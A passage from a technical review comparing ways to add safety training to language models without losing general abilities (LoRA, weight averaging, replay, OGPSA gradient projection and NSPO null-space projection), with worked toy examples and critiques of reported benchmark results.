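They then used the 14-billion-parameter model to look for the smallest update that still worked. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME24 and nearly the best on GPQA. Adding LoRA to the attention layers brought no clear benefit. Within each MLP layer, changing only the up-projection, the matrix that expands the representation, worked about as well as changing all three matrices, and better on coding. Training only layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 matched training all of them on AIME24 and GPQA but did slightly worse on coding.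 Training only layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave a clearly worse trade-off.

Their theory explains why a higher rank can do harm. It describes a linear model that has learned an old task and then trains on a new one that depends on different input directions. The new data contain a little noise in the old directions, and the best way to ignore that noise is to set the old weights to zero. Full fine-tuning, run until it converges, does this and loses the old task completely. LoRA can't change that many directions. It uses the rank it needs for the new task, and only the surplus erases parts of the old one:

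old-task loss ≤ *C* × surplus rank / intrinsic dimension of the old task + a small term

*C* is the loss of a model that has forgotten the old task entirely. The intrinsic dimension measures how evenly the old task's weights are spread over different directions. Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 4, a surplus of 3. If the old task has an intrinsic dimension of 100, the limit is 3% of *C*. If the dimension is 3, the limit is *C* itself, so the theorem doesn't rule out complete forgetting. Another theorem shows that LoRA can't learn the new task well if that task needs many more directions than the rank allows.

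The theory therefore favours LoRA when the new behaviour is simple and the old skill is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal and reasoning fit this description, but they didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either in a real model. In their experiments, LoRA failed to give a good trade-off on the chat model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They suggest this is because following instructions has a lower dimension than reasoning. But that model was also much smaller than the others, and the three tests they used cover cause and effect, reading comprehension and logical inference more than following instructions.

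The main comparison may overstate LoRA's advantage, because full fine-tuning used the same learning rate as LoRA, 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is 50 times the rate that Mou, Sun and their colleagues used for full fine-tuning, and a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's reasoning ability. The paper also does not test jailbreaks. Even so, it provides good evidence that LoRA can teach reasoning models to refuse plain harmful requests with little loss of reasoning ability.

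### Conflicting evidence on LoRA

Sun and colleagues found that LoRA made the loss worse, but Mou and colleagues used the same two chat models and found that it prevented most of the loss. The table gives the results of supervised training on safety data alone, as percentages.

| Study and model | Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Qwen | IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
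| Sun, Qwen | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| Sun, Llama | IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 51.2 |
| Mou, Qwen | MATH500 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| Mou, Qwen | MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Mou, Llama | MATH500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |

Mou and colleagues' LoRA models still became much safer. The share of unsafe answers to WildJailbreak prompts fell from 40.1% to 7.8% for Qwen and from 18.3% to 0.5% for Llama.

The learning rate is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Both teams used 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, but Sun and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and Mou and colleagues used 10⁻⁵. LoRA rates can't be compared directly with full fine-tuning rates, because they apply to two thin matrices rather than to the weights themselves. Comparing LoRA runs with each other is more informative, and among those the worst results came at the highest rate. But the teams also used different safety data, so this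 comparison can't isolate the effect of the rate.

The choice of tests also explains some of the conflict. With LoRA, Qwen lost 2 points on MMLU in one study and 1 in the other. The large loss was on IFEval, which Mou and colleagues didn't use. Their nearest substitute was MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4o. Qwen scored 7.65 out of 10 on it before LoRA training and 7.64 after. A model can hold a good conversation and still miss an instruction about word count, so LoRA may have done some harm that MT-Bench couldn't detect.

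Sun and colleagues' LoRA run also made Qwen safer than full fine-tuning did, with jailbreak resistance of 95.5% against 90.5%. Some of the extra loss may result from the extra safety. Their Llama results under DPO are consistent with this, since LoRA kept far more instruction following than full fine-tuning (59.0% against 41.2%) and gave less jailbreak resistance (87.4% against 97.7%). But the extra safety can't be the whole explanation, because in supervised training Llama lost 6 points more on IFEval with LoRA than with full fine-tuning and became no safer.

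LoRA preserved most abilities in Mou and colleagues' chat models. This counts against the idea that LoRA suits reasoning models but fails on chat models, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory would suggest. Instruction following may still be unusually fragile. Researchers could test this by repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment with LoRA learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ and comparing IFEval scores at equal safety.

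It is also unclear why LoRA helps when it does. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA changed the weights of most layers more than full fine-tuning did, so small updates alone don't explain it. They propose that LoRA helps because its changes are nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights. On a scale where 0 means no overlap, the highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But they compared only the top eight directions of matrices that have thousands. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a smaller difference in overlap between the two methods, and removing more of the overlap after training brought only modest and inconsistent gains.

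Low-rank updates don't prevent forgetting in general. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes the reverse problem, in which LoRA training on an ordinary task weakens the effects of a model's earlier safety training.

### Choosing by data, compute and access

A developer who has the weights from before and after safety training, but no training data, can still average the two sets. Trying ten values of the mixing weight α takes ten rounds of testing and no training. Averaging makes most sense when the safety-trained model is safer than it needs to be, because averaging will probably remove some of that safety.

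LoRA is the natural choice for someone with safety data but little general data or memory. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) reports that storing the frozen weights in 4 bits lets LoRA fine-tune models with over 70 billion parameters on consumer hardware. LoRA also preserves general ability well over repeated training. When Mou and colleagues added new types of jailbreak in three rounds, Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 53.7% with LoRA and to 44.7% with full DPO. It is sensible to start with a low learning rate and check that the model has become safer. For a chat model, the tests should include IFEval.

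LoRA also combines easily with averaging, because averaging a LoRA-trained model with its original just multiplies the correction by α. A developer can therefore train once and adjust the correction's strength afterwards.

Replay suits developers who have the original instruction data and can train for longer. They can cover far more skills than an outsider with one public dataset, and can add examples for any skill that declines. The KL penalty is worth tuning in reinforcement learning, where it is usually already part of training, but it protects ordinary abilities only if the training includes ordinary prompts. EWC has a narrower use, for developers who can use the old data to measure each parameter's importance but can't keep the data for training. It would be the last of these remedies to try, because there is so little evidence on it from large language models.

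## Projecting the safety gradient away from general abilities

Gradient projection estimates which changes to a model would hurt general abilities such as mathematics and instruction following, whereas LoRA, weight averaging and penalties only limit how much safety training changes the model. The developer computes gradients on a small sample of general-purpose data, called the reference set, and treats them as the directions that general abilities depend on. Before each update, the developer removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions.

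The toy model from the first section had a mathematics gradient of (2, 0) and a safety gradient of (−4, −4). Removing the safety gradient's component along the mathematics gradient leaves (0, −4), which gives the step in *b* alone that reduced the safety loss without affecting mathematics.

### Earlier projection methods

Projection comes from continual learning, where researchers developed it on small image classifiers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, keep a few examples from each old task. Before each update, they compute the inner product of the new gradient with the gradient on each old task's examples. If any inner product is negative, they replace the new gradient with the nearest one that has no negative inner product with any of the old tasks' gradients. This lets the losses on old tasks fall but should keep them from rising. On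 20 tasks of recognising digits rotated by different angles, their network averaged 86% accuracy, against 55% with EWC and 53% with ordinary training. Training on later tasks raised accuracy on earlier ones by 5 points on average.

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store gradients instead of examples and make every update perpendicular to all the stored gradients, whether or not there is a conflict. They use gradients of the network's output for the correct class, not of its loss, because the loss gradient is close to zero when the network already classifies an example confidently, so it carries little information about what to protect. After training on five digit tasks in turn, their network scored 79.5% on the first, against 60.6% with ordinary training. The stored gradients go out of date as the parameters change, and the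 method worked worse with large learning rates.

In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) pass sample examples through the network and record the inputs to each layer. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, to pick the few directions that account for most of those inputs. Later updates to the layer must be perpendicular to these directions, so its output for inputs along them doesn't change. For example, if a layer has two weights and receives the input (1, 1), its output is the sum of the weights. Adding an amount to one weight and subtracting the same amount from the other leaves the output unchanged, whether the amount is 1 or 100. The protection therefore doesn't depend on small steps, but it covers only the stored input directions.

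### The geometry in two dimensions

Gradient episodic memory is slow because it computes a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced these with one gradient, computed on a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks. The cheaper rule protects only the average, so a step can still harm one old task if it helps the others enough. But the correction is now simple enough to do by hand:

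projected gradient = *s* − (*s*·*r* / *r*·*r*) × *r*

Here *s* is the new gradient, which in this setting is the safety gradient, *r* is the reference gradient, and the dot stands for the inner product.

Suppose *r* is (1, 1) and *s* is (1, −3). Their inner product is 1 − 3 = −2. Training moves against the gradient, so an ordinary safety step with a small learning rate η raises the reference loss by about 2η. The formula multiplies *r* by −2/2 = −1 and subtracts the result from *s*, which gives (2, −2). This vector's inner product with *r* is zero, so a small corrected step leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order.

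The correction reduces safety progress. An ordinary step would have lowered the safety loss by about η × (*s*·*s*), or 10η. The corrected step lowers it by η × (1 × 2 + 3 × 2), or 8η, which is 80% as much.

Now suppose the safety gradient is (3, 1). Its inner product with *r* is 4, so there is no conflict, and an ordinary safety step would also improve the reference task. Chaudhry's rule leaves this step unchanged because it uses one-sided projection, which corrects a gradient only when the inner product is negative. Full projection, as in orthogonal gradient descent, applies the formula every time. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which lowers the safety loss by only 2η instead of 10η and no longer improves the reference task.

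Full projection keeps a fraction 1 − c² of the safety progress, where c is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. In these examples, c is about −0.45 and 0.89. Gradients in large models are usually much closer to perpendicular, and at c = 0.1 full projection would keep 99% of the progress.

To first order, one-sided projection is never worse than full projection on either task when there is one reference gradient. But full projection is easy to apply with several reference gradients, and it doesn't depend on getting the sign of the inner product right, which may be hard with a small batch.

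*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one-sided projection for the reverse problem, in which a user's fine-tuning erodes a model's safety. When the user's gradient opposes the safety gradient, the method removes the opposing part. It then adds a multiple of the safety gradient to the update. *SAVeR²*, which the next section covers, protects reasoning during reinforcement learning and also projects only when there is a conflict.

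### How OGPSA works

Sun and colleagues call their method orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment, or OGPSA. It uses full projection, even though their pseudocode describes the step as removing "conflicting components". The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose two reference sets. One has 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with scored answers, and stands for helpfulness. The other has 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, and stands for truthfulness.
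2. Calculate the gradient of the average loss on each set. This gives two lists of numbers, each as long as the model's list of parameters.
3. Convert them into two perpendicular directions of length 1, *u*₁ and *u*₂. Together these define the capability subspace, the set of directions that safety updates must avoid.
4. Calculate the safety gradient *s* on the next batch of safety data.
5. Subtract its part along each direction, which leaves *s* − (*s*·*u*₁)*u*₁ − (*s*·*u*₂)*u*₂, and update the model with the result.
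6. Repeat steps 4 and 5. After every 30 updates in supervised fine-tuning, or every 5 in DPO, go back to step 2 and recompute the directions for the current model.

Step 3 uses the Gram–Schmidt process because removing the safety gradient's overlap with one ability's gradient can restore its overlap with another. In a model with three parameters, for example, the helpfulness gradient might be (2, 0, 0), the truthfulness gradient (1, 1, 0) and the safety gradient (3, −2, 5). Removing the safety gradient's overlap with helpfulness leaves (0, −2, 5). Removing the overlap with truthfulness from that leaves (1, −1, 5), which overlaps with helpfulness again.

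Gram–Schmidt avoids this by making the two directions perpendicular first. It scales the helpfulness gradient to (1, 0, 0), then subtracts the part of the truthfulness gradient that lies along it, leaving (0, 1, 0). Removing the safety gradient's components along these two directions gives (0, 0, 5), which is perpendicular to both original gradients. If two reference gradients are nearly parallel, the subtraction leaves almost nothing of one of them, and the algorithm drops it.

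The experiments used 10,000 harmful requests from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset as safety data, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. For DPO, the rejected answer to each request was the most unsafe one in the original dataset. The reference examples for DPO were also pairs, with a high-scoring or correct chosen answer. With batches of 128, three passes of supervised training take about 234 updates and one pass of DPO takes about 78, so OGPSA estimates the capability subspace only about 8 times in supervised training and 16 times in DPO.

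OGPSA differs from Farajtabar and colleagues' orthogonal gradient descent in three ways. First, it keeps the reference examples, so it can recompute its directions when they go out of date. Second, it compresses 200 examples into one direction, whereas orthogonal gradient descent protects the output on each stored example separately. An OGPSA update can therefore make the model worse on some reference examples and better on others, as long as the changes cancel out. Third, it relies on loss gradients, which Farajtabar and colleagues avoided. That is probably less of a problem for language models, since they rarely predict ordinary text with near certainty.

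The example DPO command in the code that Sun, Zhang and colleagues released as *OGPSA* lists only an UltraFeedback set as its reference data. Reproducing the work with that command unchanged would leave out the truthfulness data.

### Why the projected step is the steepest one allowed

Many directions are perpendicular to the reference gradients, and a developer would like the one that improves safety fastest. Sun and colleagues prove that the projected gradient provides it. Their proposition considers every direction *v* of length 1 whose inner product with each reference gradient is zero. Among these, the safety loss falls fastest along

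*v* = −(projected safety gradient) / (its length)

The proof takes four steps:

1. For a small step along *v*, the rate at which the safety loss changes is *s*·*v*. The aim is to make this as negative as possible.
2. Split the safety gradient into *s* = *p* + *q*, where *p* lies in the capability subspace and *q* is perpendicular to it. The projected gradient is *q*.
3. Every allowed *v* is perpendicular to the subspace, so *p*·*v* is zero and *s*·*v* equals *q*·*v*.
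4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never more negative than minus the product of their lengths. Since *v* has length 1, *q*·*v* can't be lower than minus the length of *q*. It reaches that value when *v* points directly against *q*.

The argument assumes that *q* isn't zero. If the whole safety gradient lay inside the capability subspace, projection would leave nothing to learn from.

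The proposition is correct, but it finds the best step only among those that leave the reference losses exactly unchanged to first order. A developer has no reason to exclude steps that improve general ability. When the safety gradient was (3, 1), the best step under the proposition's rule kept 20% of the safety progress. If the rule had only forbidden the reference loss from rising, the best step would have been the ordinary one, which does better on both tasks. The proposition also covers only the loss on the training and reference data, one small step at a time. A later section covers the effect of many larger steps.

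### Results on two chat models

Sun and colleagues applied OGPSA to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct during supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and the two in sequence. The table shows their average scores, in percentages, on six general tests and on four safety tests. "Plain" means the same safety training without projection.

| Model and training | General: before | Plain | Projected | Safety: before | Plain | Projected |
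|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 56.9 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen, DPO | 56.9 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 72.6 | 78.9 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Llama, SFT | 49.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 62.7 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama, DPO | 49.3 | 40.4 | 49.2 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 62.7 | 79.7 | 80.0 |

Projection recovered more than half of the loss in general abilities in every row, and nearly all of it for Llama under DPO. That row has the paper's most convincing result. Plain DPO cut Llama's score on IFEval, which tests following explicit instructions, from 67.3% to 41.2%, while DPO with projection cut it only to 63.8%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gap between the two trained models' scores is more than seven standard errors.

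Llama does worse on the two hardest safety tests, StrongReject and WildChat, even though its safety averages barely change. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, and the WildChat test measures how often the model refuses toxic requests that real users sent to a chatbot.

| Model and training | StrongReject: plain | Projected | WildChat: plain | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 90.5 | 87.4 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
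| Qwen, DPO | 63.6 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 95.5 | 97.1 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama, SFT | 97.3 | 94.8 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama, DPO | 97.7 | 85.9 | 42.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 99.9 | 94.5 | 59.4 | 45.8 |

Llama became less safe on both tests under all three kinds of training. Its average held up because it did better on the other two, XSTest and a set of questions built on stereotypes. Plain DPO had made Llama worse on both than it was before any extra safety training. On the stereotype questions, for example, its refusals fell from 89.9% to 70.3%, and projection brought them back to 75.9%. So part of what projection preserved for Llama was safe behaviour it already had.

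The team ran XSTest only on its unsafe prompts, so the higher refusal rates could be real improvements or a sign of more over-refusal.

Projection compares well with the other remedies in the same experiments. In five of the six settings, its average scores for general ability and safety were both at least as high as those of weight averaging, although the general scores were practically tied in one of the five. In the sixth, weight averaging scored 0.3 points higher on general ability but 7 points lower on safety. Giving the safety-trained model more weight would have made the averaged model safer but probably less capable, so weight averaging is unlikely to have caught up.

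In the two settings with DPO, mixing in 10,000 general examples preserved slightly more of Llama's capability than projection did, but left the model 17 and 11 points less safe. In supervised training, LoRA made Qwen safer than projection did but reduced its capability more.

The pattern also held for smaller models. Supervised training lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's IFEval score from 22.6% to 17.2%, but the score was 23.8% with projection. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.7% to 51.4% without projection and to 54.0% with it. However, the larger model's HHH score was 1.7 points lower with projection than without.

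A side experiment on mathematics is much less informative. With projection, Qwen's score on GSM8K's school-level word problems rose from 89.6% to 90.8% under supervised training and from 90.7% to 91.2% under DPO. Scores on two sets of competition problems all changed by less than 0.6 points. These differences are within the noise, and without scores from before safety training, we can't tell whether that training had reduced the model's mathematical ability.

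### Recomputing the headline average

Sun and colleagues summarise each method with "Avg. Gain", the mean of the relative changes described earlier across all ten tests. For Qwen under supervised training, Avg. Gain is 33.9% without projection and 39.1% with it. A reader could easily take this to mean that projection improved the model by about 5% overall.

One safety test accounts for most of both figures. Qwen refused 16.0% of the toxic WildChat requests before training and 64.2% after plain training, a relative gain of 301%. Divided by ten for the average, this gain contributes 30 of the 33.9 points. With projection, Qwen refused 57.6% of the requests, which lowers the average by about 4 points.

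Projection's advantage comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Qwen scored 3.33% there before safety training, 0.79% after plain training and 3.61% with projection. The relative change was therefore a 76% loss with plain training and an 8% gain with projection, a difference that adds about 8.5 points to projection's average. Plain training does better on the other nine tests, with an average of 46.2% compared with 42.5% for projection.

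SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, and the difference is far larger than its standard error, so it isn't due to chance. But it is only 2.8 correct answers per hundred questions, and it shouldn't decide which method looks better overall.

Safety training lowered Qwen's plain average on the six general tests by 3.3 points, and projection reduced this loss to 1.2 points. Projection also lowered the safety average from 85.4% to 83.1%. All of the remaining general loss comes from AdvGLUE, the test with tampered inputs, where projection hardly helped. Together, the other five tests ended slightly higher than before safety training.

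The projected model's HHH score is uncertain. The main results list it as 89.97%, but the follow-up experiments list it as 87.07% and list 89.97% as the score of a version with 150 reference examples per set. With the lower score, the general loss would be 1.7 points instead of 1.2.

The value of this trade depends on what else a developer could gain by giving up 2.3 points of safety. Stopping plain training a little earlier might also have reduced the loss of general ability, and the paper has no trade-off curve to rule this out. But weaker training alone probably wouldn't do as well as projection, given that the weight-averaged Qwen model was almost 10 points less safe than the projected one and had slightly less general ability.

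### How the reference data affect the result

Under DPO, each kind of reference data mainly protected the skills it covered, and Qwen did best when both kinds were used as separate directions. Sun and colleagues say that supervised training shows the same trends, but the figures support only part of that claim.

| Reference data, Qwen with SFT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | HHH | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
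| None (plain training) | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.2 | 73.4 | 58.0 | 87.5 | 91.6 |
| Truthfulness only | 3.7 | 73.1 | 62.9 | 87.9 | 86.1 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Both, as two directions | 3.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 87.1 | 87.4 |

Nearly all the benefit here came from the truthfulness data. Adding a separate helpfulness direction brought no clear benefit, and a single direction averaged over both sets did about as well as two. The truthfulness data also protected instruction following much better than the helpfulness data did, even though the helpfulness set, UltraFeedback, is a collection of instructions.

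Another experiment makes it harder to say what the directions represent. The team replaced both reference sets with 200 problems from GSM8K. After supervised training, Qwen scored 3.4% on SimpleQA, almost as high as with the truthfulness data, and 60.6% on IFEval. Its jailbreak resistance was 91.2%, slightly better than with plain training. School mathematics contains few of the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests, so this projection can't have worked by protecting those facts one by one.

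A possible explanation is that GSM8K and HaluEval both consist of questions with definite answers, so their gradients may capture a readiness to answer such questions, which training on refusals suppresses. This would fit the earlier suspicion that much of the drop on SimpleQA comes from the model declining to answer. Counting declined answers separately from wrong ones would test this.

The method needs very little reference data. With 50 examples per set instead of 200, Qwen scored 3.4% on SimpleQA under both supervised training and DPO, and 61.7% on IFEval under supervised training. Under DPO, its IFEval scores with 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples were 61.2%, 64.3%, 61.9% and 63.4%. These scores show no trend, so differences of 2 or 3 points between single runs probably mean little.

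In the main results for Qwen under supervised training, projection raised the IFEval score from 57.3% to 63.0%, a gain of only 1.9 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. But seven variants with other reference data, sample sizes or refresh intervals, all including truthfulness data, scored between 61.7% and 64.1%, so the gain is very probably real. Under DPO, plain training scored 63.2%, and five of the seven versions that refreshed every 5 steps scored lower. Projection evidently did not improve Qwen's instruction following under DPO, probably because plain DPO had done little damage to it.

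### Refreshing the directions

A direction that protects truthfulness at the start of training may not protect it 50 updates later, because gradients change as the parameters move. The team tested this by varying how often OGPSA recomputed its two directions.

| Refresh interval, Qwen | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, plain | 0.8 | 57.3 | 90.5 |
| SFT, never refreshed | 1.0 | 58.0 | 89.0 |
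| SFT, every 30 steps | 3.6 | 63.0 | 87.4 |
| SFT, every 15 steps | 3.6 | 64.1 | 87.7 |
| SFT, every 5 steps | 3.7 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| DPO, plain | 1.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 1.5 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 2.9 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | 3.4 | 63.4 | 72.6 |
| DPO, every 2 steps | 3.5 | 59.9 | 80.6 |

Directions computed once, before training, gave almost no protection. This counts against any version of the method that stores gradients and discards the data, as orthogonal gradient descent does. In supervised training, estimating the directions eight times over the whole run was enough, and doing so more often brought no clear improvement. DPO needed more frequent estimates, even though it ran for a third as many updates.

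### Time and memory

Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in. Projection is therefore much faster than this form of replay, but it still increased training time by 61%, well above the "negligible" overhead that Sun and colleagues expected from their analysis of the algorithm.

Computing the reference gradients can account for only a small part of the extra time. If each of the 8 estimates used all 400 examples, the model processed 3,200 examples on top of the 30,000 in three passes through the safety data, or about 11% more. Most of the rest is probably spent on the projection itself, which combines lists with billions of entries at every update. A more efficient implementation might reduce this time.

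The two directions also take up memory, adding 14 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters, as many as EWC adds. Each further protected ability would add another 7 billion. Developers who want separate directions for mathematics, coding and several languages would soon run out of memory, though the results with averaged data suggest that they may not always need them.

### Why projection sometimes improves safety

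Projection should slow safety training because, to first order, a projected step can't reduce the safety loss faster than an ordinary step from the same point with the same learning rate. Under supervised training, jailbreak resistance did fall slightly in all three sizes of Qwen. Under DPO, however, it rose in all three, from 74.8% to 80.0% for the smallest, from 59.8% to 64.4% for the middle one, and from 63.6% to 72.6% for the largest. The largest model also improved on the other three safety tests.

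The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. All seven versions of the largest model that refreshed every 5 steps, with different reference data and sample sizes, scored between 70.7% and 72.9% on StrongReject. The score also rose with more frequent refreshing, reaching 80.6% at every 2 steps. That run had the lowest IFEval score of the group, so refreshing very often seems to improve safety further but weaken instruction following.

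The improvement is consistent with the mathematics, which concerns the loss on the safety training data. StrongReject tests whether refusal carries over to jailbreaks, and a model can fit its training pairs quickly without learning much that helps there. The comparison also holds only for one projected step and one plain step taken from the same starting point. After dozens of updates, the two models have different weights, and the projected model's may be better.

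The form of the DPO data suggests a more specific explanation. Each safety pair contrasts a polished refusal from GPT-4o-mini with an unsafe answer from the original dataset, while each reference pair contrasts a better answer with a worse one. Both kinds of data may therefore train the model to prefer well-written answers in general, which lowers the loss on the safety pairs without teaching the model to recognise harm. Full projection would remove that shared part of the safety gradient and leave a gradient more specific to refusal. If so, the two gradients agree along the removed directions, and the safety gain comes from discarding that agreement. The forgetting argument instead assumes that the overlap harms general skills.

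The Llama results are evidence against any simple version of this idea. Llama was trained on the same pairs, but its jailbreak resistance under DPO was 12 points lower with projection. However, it had almost no room to improve, because its resistance was already 97.7% without projection.

Repeating the Qwen experiment with one-sided projection would help show whether jailbreak resistance improves because projection removes the part of the safety gradient that agrees with the reference gradient. One-sided projection keeps that part, so if removing it is the cause, the improvement should mostly disappear. Researchers could also record the inner products during training to see directly whether the gradients agree or conflict. A third run could project away two random directions, recomputed every 5 steps. In a model this large, random directions barely overlap with the safety gradient, so if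 that run also became safer, the cause would have to be something other than the reference data.

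## Projection during reinforcement learning

OGPSA trains on answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning, the safety gradient is noisier because it comes from a few scored samples of the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning also usually includes a KL penalty as a safeguard, which projection can replace or supplement.

Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), which Niu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, adds projection to GRPO and drops the KL penalty. It is designed to keep each layer's output the same on general text. *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, keeps the penalty and trains on reasoning problems alongside safety data. It is designed only to stop safety updates from lowering the model's score on reasoning problems.

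### Weight changes that leave a layer's output alone

Before safety training, Niu and colleagues pass 1,000 general examples through the model, a mixture of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. At each layer they record the input for every token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Placed side by side as columns, these lists form a matrix *K*. If *W* is the layer's weight matrix, its outputs on the general examples are *WK*. Safety training adds some change Δ to the weights, and the outputs become

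(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK* + Δ*K*

If Δ*K* = 0, the change Δ does not affect the outputs, however large it is. Such changes make up the null space of *K*, and NSPO restricts safety updates to it.

Suppose a layer takes two numbers and produces two, and the rows of *W* are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The general examples supply two inputs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), which point in the same direction. For (1, 2), the layer outputs (1 + 2, 0 + 2), or (3, 2). Now suppose the safety gradient has rows (5, 0) and (5, 5), and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary step would change the rows of *W* to (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the output for (1, 2) would change to (2.5, 0.5).

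NSPO first removes the part of each gradient row that lies along (1, 2). This leaves (4, −2) and (2, −1), whose inner products with (1, 2) are zero. After the step, the rows of *W* are (0.6, 1.2) and (−0.2, 1.1), and the output for (1, 2) is still (3, 2). The layer can still learn. For example, its output for (1, 0) moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, −0.2). But if a harmful prompt produced an input along (1, 2), this layer couldn't learn to treat it differently.

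The projection also reduces safety progress. To first order, the drop in the safety loss is proportional to the squared length of the projected gradient. Here the squared length falls from 75 to 25, so the step makes a third of the progress it would make without projection. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step won't increase the safety loss simply by noting that a squared length is never negative.

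### Finding the unused directions

A thousand examples contain far more tokens than a layer has inputs, so *K* is very wide and hard to store. Niu and colleagues instead use *KK*ᵀ, the product of *K* and its transpose. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 regardless of the number of tokens. Singular value decomposition splits it into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squared amounts by which the recorded inputs extend along that direction. If it is zero, no recorded input extends along that direction.

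In the example, *KK*ᵀ has rows (5, 10) and (10, 20). Its eigenvalues are 25 along (1, 2) and 0 along (2, −1), so updates may only be along (2, −1).

Real inputs extend at least slightly in almost every direction, and a strict rule would leave almost nothing to train. NSPO therefore treats every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.0005 as unused. The outputs can now change a little, but the algebra still gives a limit:

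total squared change in outputs ≤ 0.0005 × total squared change in weights

The total on the left covers every token in the general examples. A higher threshold lets safety training change the model more, but weakens this protection proportionally.

The protection extends to every layer of the network. If the first layer's outputs on the general examples stay the same, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on to the last layer. This assumes that the projection covers every weight that training changes and that the optimiser applies the projected step unchanged. Niu and colleagues can compute NSPO's directions once because they are layer inputs, which the projection keeps almost constant, whereas OGPSA uses gradients and has to keep refreshing them.

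### Why NSPO drops the KL penalty

Niu and colleagues object that the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its unsafe earlier version, which works against the safety reward.

Another weakness is that the penalty acts directly only on the training prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes the forgetting of earlier tasks to this limitation.

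Niu and colleagues compared three versions of the training. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but significantly damaged their general abilities. Adding the penalty prevented much of that damage but also removed much of the safety gain. NSPO kept most of the safety gain and most of the general abilities. This comparison is the most useful in the paper because GRPO without the penalty differs from NSPO only in the projection.

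The comparison with the penalty is less convincing. Niu and colleagues give the penalty's weight as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix, and these would have very different effects. They also report results for only one weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better.

Dropping the penalty saves time because the trainer no longer runs the original model on every answer. On Llama, a training step took 81 seconds with neither safeguard, 85 with projection and 108 with the KL penalty. On Qwen, the times were 94, 102 and 129 seconds. Projection added only 5% to 8%, compared with 61% for OGPSA in supervised fine-tuning. The increase was smaller partly because NSPO computes no new reference gradients. Peak memory rose by about 3 gigabytes.

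### NSPO's results

The training used about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF (40% of the dataset), and a separate safety model, Llama Guard 4, scored the answers. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in the first two rows.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.83 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.18 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 41.88 | 19.54 | 34.15 | 16.81 |
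| MATH | 74.80 | 75.05 | 27.55 | 27.10 |
| GSM8K | 81.65 | 81.96 | 75.44 | 76.42 |
| MMLU | 71.71 | 71.74 | 63.79 | 63.64 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.07 | 24.05 | 13.37 | 13.43 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.35 | 94.33 | 96.15 | 93.23 |

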